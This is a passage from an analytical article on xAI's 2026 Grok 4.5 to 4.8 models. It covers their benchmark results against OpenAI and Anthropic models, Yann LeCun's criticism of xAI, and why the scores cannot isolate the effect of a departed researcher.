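| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | Probably the same as 4.5 | 61 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | More than 4.6 | – |
| Grok 4.8 | Still in testing in early December | – | – |

Grok 4.5 was the first product of xAI's work with Cursor. The two companies had announced a partnership in April that gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for \$60 billion. SpaceX announced the purchase in June and completed it on 14 August, two days after releasing Grok 4.6, though some reports treat it as complete by the time Grok 4.5 came out. Through the partnership, xAI trained Grok on Cursor's data before the purchase was complete. It pretrained a new 1.5-trillion-parameter base, called V9, and then gave it supplemental training on that data.

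Musk called the result "an Opus-class model", only faster and cheaper. The company's own chart showed the model ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, though Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that the company did not claim to beat its competitors' largest and latest models. Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, thought SpaceX was "late to the party" with a coding model, but saw the release as a sign that its AI business did more than rent out computers.

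Grok 4.6 followed five weeks later and was a larger improvement than one would expect from its version number. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) credits a longer supplemental training run, selected data written by other models, high-quality engineering data, and "an improved optimizer and training recipe". The company then used Grok 4.5 to rewrite the worked examples that taught the new model to answer, discarded the faulty ones, and finished with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

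Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5 scored 62 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to *Grok 4.6一夜追平OpenAI，马斯克打了一场翻身仗* (2026) by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. At \$0.84 per task, Grok 4.6 was also cheap for its score. It cost \$2 per million input tokens and \$6 per million output tokens, compared with \$5 and \$25 for Opus 5.

Despite the near tie, the models differed widely on some tests. In the company's own table, Grok 4.6 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 on a test of professional work and clearly higher on legal tasks. On Terminal-Bench, where a model has to complete long jobs by typing commands, it scored 26 percent, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored about 34 percent. It also trailed both on DeepSWE, a software engineering test.

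Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models" and arrive within three or four weeks, as Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported on 13 August. It took more than five. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a new, larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder problems, many of which take hours to solve. The company compared it with Anthropic's Fable 5.1:

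| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (coding) | 40.4% | 46.3% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 65.2% | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 53.0% | 64.0% | 56.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long terminal jobs) | 20.3% | 38.0% | 57.9% |
| Harvey (legal work) | 15.8% | 19.6% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional (clinical reasoning) | 48.5% | 56.7% | 62.1% |

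Grok 4.7 improved on its predecessor on every measure, but it did not beat every current model. The company's comparison also slightly favored Grok 4.7 because it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rather than the newer GPT-6 Astra. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, noted that GPT-6 Astra beat Grok 4.7 on EEBench, one of Grok's best results.

### How far behind the leaders

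Scores from different months can be misleading because the tests change. SpaceXAI reported 69.9 percent for Grok 4.6 on CursorBench in August 2026 and 40.4 percent in September. The score fell because Cursor had released a harder version of the test. A rank, or the gap between two models on the same version of a test, is a safer way to compare Grok's standing against the leader in January and December.

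Of these measurements, the Artificial Analysis ranking from May is the closest in time to Yang's departure. Grok 4.3 ranked 17th, and 第一财经 describes a clear gap between it and the leading models. The ranking is at best a rough guide to January, since Grok 4.3 did not exist then and competitors had released new models in between. The ranking and Musk's admission in March about the coding tools both indicate that xAI was well behind in early 2026. Nothing suggests that it had been level with the leaders until Yang left.

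By mid-August the gap had shrunk to two points. Grok 4.5, at 56, would have been seven points behind Opus 5, so most of the remaining gap closed in five weeks. It is less certain how long the gap stayed that small. Grok 4.7 had mixed results against Fable 5.1 in September, and by November Musk placed Grok 4.8 behind Opus 5.5. He was probably right, since he had an incentive to say the opposite. Grok ended the year much closer to the leaders than it had been in spring, but still behind them, and perhaps further behind than in August.

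### LeCun's verdict

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and the founder of AMI Labs, told CNBC in June that xAI was "kind of a failure, frankly". TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026) reports his reasons, which were that the founding team had left, that Musk would struggle to hire top researchers after how he had treated them, and that xAI was renting out its data centers because it had no other way to recover their cost. SpaceX's AI business had lost \$2.5 billion in the first quarter.

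Grok 4.5 appeared less than three weeks after LeCun's comment, and by August Axios was writing about a comeback. If by "failure" he meant that xAI could no longer build competitive models, the summer's releases refuted him. They also count against The Next Web's claim in March that "no amount of capital can rebuild a research culture" once its creators have gone, since capital did a good deal to improve the models, whatever happened to the culture.

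LeCun's claim about hiring had more support. Musk got around the problem by buying Cursor for \$60 billion, about twice what investors had thought it was worth the previous November. A company that could easily recruit the people it wanted might not have paid so much. LeCun's criticism of the data centers also had some basis. SpaceX's filings describe an agreement to supply Anthropic with computing power from about 325,000 Nvidia chips, so Colossus II was training Grok 5 while serving one of Grok's strongest competitors. That may be good business, but Axios observed that SpaceX might eventually have to choose between renting out its capacity and using it.

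LeCun was not a neutral judge, since he has long argued that large language models are the wrong route to capable AI and has a company built on an alternative. Musk was not neutral either, and reposted about ten messages praising Grok 4.6 within two hours of its release. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, was more measured, telling Axios in August, "I wouldn't say they've caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic."

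### Why the scores cannot isolate Yang's effect

Grok 4.3, the earliest of these models and the most likely to contain Yang's own work, ranked 17th. The models that came close to the top were released months after he stepped down. This doesn't show that Grok improved because he left, just as lower scores would not have shown that his absence hurt it.

Yang's effect on Grok is hard to isolate because too much else changed at once. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, xAI tripled the number of parameters and added Cursor's coding data. SpaceX brought money, engineers and data, while more than 50 researchers and engineers left. Musk also testified in April that xAI had partly trained Grok on the output of OpenAI's models, which would let it benefit from a competitor's expertise. Some people in the industry credit Cursor with the improvement, according to 第一财经, and the order of events is consistent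 with that. But the larger base model arrived at the same time, so even Cursor's contribution, which was far more visible than Yang's, is hard to separate from the other changes.

Long lead times make Yang's contribution even harder to judge. V9, the base of Grok 4.5, finished training in late May, four months after Yang's announcement, but xAI must have settled on its hyperparameters well before then. Yang could have helped to choose them, or his former colleagues could have chosen them using the published rules. He may also have advised on them after January. The larger base of Grok 4.7 is better evidence that xAI could pretrain a strong model without its founders, though some of the preparation may also date from their time.

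Any effect of better tuning would also be small compared with that of other changes. Grok gained five points on the index between July and August, apparently without a new base model, which was more than twice its remaining distance from the leader. If xAI had chosen a slightly worse learning rate for V9 because Yang was away, the later stages of training could easily have hidden the damage. However, part of the five-point gain came from an improved optimizer, so somebody at the company was still doing good work in the field that Yang and Ba knew best.

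Yang's absence would be most likely to show in Grok 5. At 6 trillion parameters, the model would be more than 200 times the size of the largest one in the DeepMind team's tests of scaling rules, and a mistake in its settings would be correspondingly expensive. xAI has also failed to deliver Grok 5 on time, but the company replaced its staff, its training software and its plans for the data in one year, and those changes are enough to explain a delay without a mistuned learning rate.
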